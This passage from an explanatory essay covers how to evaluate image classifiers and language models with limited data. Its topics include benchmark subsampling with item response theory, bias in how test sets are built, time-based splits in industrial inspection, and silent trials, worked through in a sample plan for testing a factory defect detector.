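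Harmonic Networks led on all five datasets, by 3.8 points on average with a standard error of about 1 point. That is good evidence for a method chosen in advance, but weaker evidence for one picked as the best of ten. The lead also depends on the set-up. When Brigato and colleagues continued training on images twice as wide and high, the baseline matched Harmonic Networks on CUB (80.6% against 80.5%) and stayed 2 points behind on CLaMM. They also tested only one family of networks.

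The ban on pretraining is artificial for a factory. An ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet scored 75.9% on the skin lesions, 6 points above the best method without pretraining. It was also 2 points better on the satellite images, although it could use only three of their 13 colour bands. It was 2 points worse on the handwriting, probably because medieval script has little in common with everyday photographs.

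*VIPriors 3* (2023) describes a later competition that kept the ban on pretraining and gave 14 teams 50 training images for each ImageNet class. For tabular data, however, the most successful approach has been heavy pretraining, as in TabPFN.

### Choosing 100 questions out of 14,000

Sometimes a large test exists, but running all of it takes too much computing time. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of more than 4,000 hours on graphics processors to test one language model on HELM, a large collection of tasks. Testers can save most of this time if a few well-chosen questions predict the full score.

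One way to choose them is item response theory, which exam boards use for standardised tests. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αθ + β)).

Here θ is the model's ability, β makes the question harder as it grows, and α sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Take two models with abilities of 0.5 and −0.5:

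| Question | α | β | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, medium difficulty | 2 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Blunt, medium difficulty | 0.2 | 0 | 52% | 48% |
| Sharp, very hard | 2 | 6 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Only the first question helps much in telling these models apart. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also argues that a question that distinguishes well between stronger and weaker models is most useful when its difficulty matches the ability of the model being tested.

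Polo and colleagues give each model several abilities instead of one. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit the formula to the answers that about 300 earlier models gave to all 14,000 questions in MMLU.
2. Sort the questions into 100 groups with similar values of α and β. Keep the most typical question in each group, and weight it by the size of the group.
3. Give the new model these 100 questions and estimate its abilities from the answers.
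4. Predict its answers to the other questions, and combine the predictions with its weighted score on the 100.

The estimates were off by about 2 points on average, and almost never by more than 4. With 100 random questions, the average error for a model that is right 65% of the time would be 3.8 points. The selection is therefore about as accurate as a random sample of roughly 360 questions.

This saving depends on new models behaving like old ones. Polo and colleagues warn that errors can be larger if a model fails easy questions but solves hard ones, or if models' abilities improve quickly, and they recommend updating the selection of questions regularly.

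Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. In one experiment, they drew the earlier and new models at random from the same pool. In the other, the earlier models were the weakest half of the pool and the new models were the best 30%, as when a developer tests a model that is better than all previous ones. The table gives the average error in points.

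| Method | Similar new models | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* method, 50 questions | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected average, 50 random questions | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of 100 random questions | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Regression predicts a model's full score from 50 answers, using a relationship learned from earlier models. It worked well on similar models without carefully chosen questions, but it failed badly on stronger ones. The *tinyBenchmarks* method did not fail on the stronger models, but it lost its advantage over a plain average. Polo and colleagues had found that their method still worked on the most recent models they tested, probably because those models were not as far ahead of the earlier ones.

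The corrected average is safer because it uses predictions only to adjust for an easy or hard sample. Suppose a model gets 60% of 50 questions right. A formula based on earlier models' results predicts 64% on those 50 questions and 60% on the rest. The sample was apparently 4 points too easy, so the estimate drops to about 56%. If the predictions are poor, the correction helps little, but the estimate still approaches the true score as the sample grows.

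Zhang and colleagues conclude that plain random sampling beats every other method if it uses twice as many questions. Their average results support this for stronger models, but for similar models, regression on 50 questions (2.9) did better than averaging over 100 random questions (3.3).

Ranking models takes more questions than roughly estimating their scores. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how often a small set of questions gives the same winner as the full benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ten well-chosen questions gave the same winner at least 80% of the time when the models differed by more than 4 points. When the models were 2 points apart, no selection of ten questions did so more than 65% of the time, but 500 questions did so more than 90% of the time, even when chosen at random. Among models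 with 8 billion parameters, 25 questions were too few to reliably settle 51% of the comparisons.

Newer work tries to rely less on complete records of earlier models' results. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) predicts scores when earlier models answered different questions, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates which predictions to trust across 133 benchmarks. A factory with a few hundred photographs has no such records and no large test to shorten, so it should keep every example of a defective part it can find.

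### Can any set of test images certify a model?

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that the size of a test set hardly matters. The usual margins of error assume that the test images are a random sample of the images a model will be used on, but most researchers collect theirs from the web or wherever else they can. If the collected images tend to be easier than the others the model will be used on, adding more of them will not help.

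Let N be the number of images the model could meet, n the number in the test set, and σ² the variance of a single score. Let ρ be the correlation, across all N images, between being in the test set and being classified correctly. The expected squared error of the measured accuracy is then

E[ρ²] × ((N − 1)/n) × (1 − n/N) × σ².

In a random sample, E[ρ²] is about 1/N, and the formula reduces to roughly σ²/n. Without random sampling, nobody can calculate ρ from the test set. In the worst case, the error stays near σ² however large n is, so the accuracy could be wrong by 50 points. Even if the correlation ρ were only 0.1, a test set containing half of all possible images would be only as informative as 100 random images.

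A larger test set doesn't correct for bias in how its examples were selected. Suppose a tenth of a factory's parts are made on the night shift, but all the test photographs show parts from the day shift. If the network is right on 95% of day-shift parts and 60% of night-shift parts, its accuracy across all parts is 91.5%, but the test result approaches 95% as more day-shift photographs are added.

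But the worst case is far too pessimistic for this factory. The night shift makes only a tenth of the parts, so it can't change the accuracy by more than 10 points. If random test photographs covered 98% of production, the missing 2% could change the result by at most 2 points. The formula's worst case requires that the model get almost all of the selected images right, or almost all of them wrong.

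Goldman and Tsotsos also allow an exception that fits factories well. If a hospital collects every X-ray it takes in a year, and its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample for that hospital. A factory can do the same with a fixed camera on a production line, because the sample only needs to represent the parts that will pass that camera.

Part of their evidence, the drop in accuracy on new ImageNet images, is also weaker than it looks. Engstrom and colleagues found that most of the drop came from how those images were selected.

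One recommendation is to examine how a model reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy. This could reveal that a factory's network is detecting dust on the lens, but it would not measure the network's miss rate. For the strictest safety limits, even testing on a random sample may be impractical. To show that a component fails less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

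For a factory, the weakest assumption is that next month's parts will resemble last month's.

### Testing on later production

*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) tested this assumption on circuit boards. Cameras check the solder joints and flag suspicious ones for a person to inspect. In the study's data, about 99% of the flags were false calls, where nothing was wrong. A model that recognised false calls could save most of the inspection work, but any real defect it cleared would be missed.

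Before the experiment, Pfab and Rothering set two targets for the model, which were to clear at least 40% of the false calls and miss at most 1% of the real defects. They sorted the data by time and built the models with the first half, holding back a random fifth of it as a test set. They then split the second half into five periods and repeated everything with ten seeds.

Two models met the targets on average in the random test. Both were random forests, and one of them (the balanced forest) gave defects and false calls equal weight. In the later periods, both let far too many defects slip:

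| Later period | Balanced forest: defects slipped | False calls cleared | Ordinary forest: defects slipped | False calls cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.3% | 67.5% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Second | 5.3% | 48.7% | 14.6% | 52.4% |
| Third | 8.6% | 65.3% | 15.0% | 65.4% |
| Fourth | 9.4% | 78.0% | 10.9% | 76.0% |
| Fifth | 9.3% | 41.5% | 11.0% | 39.7% |

The models missed the slip target from the first period after the training data, rather than getting worse slowly, so the factory would have had trouble from the start. A random split had hidden this because it put boards from the same weeks in both the training and test sets.

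Changes over time may not explain all of the failure, because the balanced forest was already unreliable in the random test. Pfab and Rothering scored each run in that test by the share of false calls it cleared, or just below zero if it broke the slip limit. The forest averaged 42% with a standard deviation of 40 points, about what five good runs and five failures would produce.

### A plan for 600 photographs

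Suppose a factory has 600 photographs, 50 from each of 12 production batches. Sixty show defective parts, five in each batch. Real defects would be less evenly spread, but equal counts make the arithmetic easier.

The factory first has to choose a question that it can answer with its data. Sixty defects are enough to decide whether a network is ready for a silent trial, in which it classifies parts on the live line but nobody acts on the results. They are too few to prove that the network is ready to replace the inspectors.

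The team sets aside the last four batches, which contain 20 defective parts and 180 good ones, as a sealed test set. It splits by batch because parts from the same batch share materials and machine settings, and it seals the latest batches because the network will be used on later production. Before training starts, the team writes down a rule that the network will go to a silent trial if it misses at most two of the 20 defective parts and flags at most 18 of the good ones.

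If the defects are independent, the first half of the rule works like this:

| True miss rate | Chance of missing at most two of 20 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 92% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 30% | 4% |

The rule nearly always passes a good network and rejects a bad one. It is unreliable for networks in between, but that is acceptable because a silent trial of a mediocre network does little harm.

The team does all its tuning on the other eight batches. It divides them into four pairs, trains on three pairs and validates on the fourth, and rotates until every pair has been used for validation once. Each training run uses 30 defective parts, and the four rounds together validate on all 40.

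The network should be compared with a simpler baseline. Accuracy is a poor guide with so few defects. In the circuit-board study, a program that called every flag a false call reached 99.2% accuracy, more than all but one of the models trained with standard metrics. A better baseline is a pretrained network left unchanged except for a final layer trained on the factory's photographs. This baseline should get as many tuning trials as the more elaborate network. If the elaborate network misses four of the 40 defects and the baseline misses seven, the difference could easily be luck, and the factory may as well keep the simpler one.

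The team should run each serious candidate with several seeds, for example five on each of the four rounds. It should compare candidates on the same rounds and look at the worst runs as well as the average. For the final system, it can train five networks on all eight batches and average their anomaly scores, so the result depends less on any one seed.

The team also has to choose the threshold using the eight batches, which can cause problems. In the circuit-board study, XGBoost could have cleared 92.5% of false calls within the slip limit if the threshold had been chosen using the test labels. With thresholds chosen beforehand, its average score was only 16%. The team should therefore test its whole threshold-setting procedure in each round, using that round's validation part only after the threshold is fixed.

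A learning curve shows whether more data would help. The team trains the network on two, four and six batches and validates it on the same parts each time. Suppose it misses ten, six and four of the 40 defects. If the network trained on six batches catches every defect that the one trained on two batches caught, the two networks disagree on six defects and the six-batch network is right about all of them, which is unlikely to be luck. The drop from six misses to four could be luck. The team can also compare training on 150 photographs from three batches with training on 150 from six. If the six batches give better results, the factory should photograph more batches instead of more parts from each one.

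The team opens the sealed test only then, and only once. Suppose the final system misses one defect and flags nine good parts, so it passes. The 95% Wilson intervals are 0.9% to 23.6% for its miss rate and 2.7% to 9.2% for its false alarm rate. Both assume that parts are independent. If misses within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, the 20 defects provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the upper limit for the miss rate rises to about 33%. Four batches are too few to measure that correlation.

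Even if the network had caught every defect, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 14%. The test can rule out a network that misses half of the defects, but it can't show that the miss rate is below 10%, or that this network is slightly better than another. If the team changes the network after seeing the result, the four batches become development data and the next sealed test needs new batches.

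### The silent trial

Hospitals have the most published experience with silent trials, which *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls shadow mode. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that predicts from ultrasound images whether a baby's swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients, because it predicted surgery for every kidney.

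The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, so the researchers first adjusted for age and side, but this hardly helped. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEG files before giving them to the network, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

That repair used the results of the first silent trial, so those patients could no longer provide an independent test. Kwong and colleagues added them to the training data, retrained the network and ran a second silent trial, in which the network reached 0.91. A larger test set drawn from the original files would not have revealed the problem.

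Smaller drops are common too. In *DEPLOYR*'s silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results, AUROC was generally several points lower on live data than on past records. Some information in the records was not available when the models had to predict. The paper recommends using silent-trial results for the final decision to deploy.

A silent trial also shows how common the cases are in practice. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 10.1% of live examinations preceded a patient's decline, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test set. This difference matters to the factory because it collected defects on purpose. If the network misses 5% of defects and flags 5% of good parts, about two-thirds of the flagged parts are defective when 10% of all parts are. On a line where only 1% of parts are defective, the share falls to about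 one-sixth, so most of the same network's alarms would be false.

Suppose the line makes 500 parts a day, five of them defective. Over 60 working days, the silent trial will include 300 defective parts. If the network misses at most eight, the factory can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, provided the misses don't cluster in a few batches. The factory should also check the results month by month, because a good average could hide a network that is getting worse. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* did this for 1,052 hospital admissions over six months.

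The inspectors' decisions serve as the correct answers, but inspectors make mistakes. If the network flags a defect they overlooked, the trial counts it as a false alarm. A second person should therefore check the parts on which the network and the inspectors disagree, and a random sample of the parts both passed.

The trial covers one line over 60 days. It can't show how the network will perform on another line, with a new supplier's material, or on a kind of defect that didn't occur. The factory therefore has to keep measuring the network's performance after it starts to rely on it, which is harder than running the trial. Pfab and Rothering point out that nobody inspects the parts a model clears, so the factory no longer learns which defects the model missed.

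One suggestion is to inspect a random sample of the cleared parts. In this example, though, only about one cleared part in 1,900 would be defective, so inspectors would have to check thousands to notice a change in that rate. They could find missed defects faster by concentrating on parts that scored just below the threshold. They could also occasionally send known defective parts down the line, which is cheap but tests only the kinds of defect the factory already knows.
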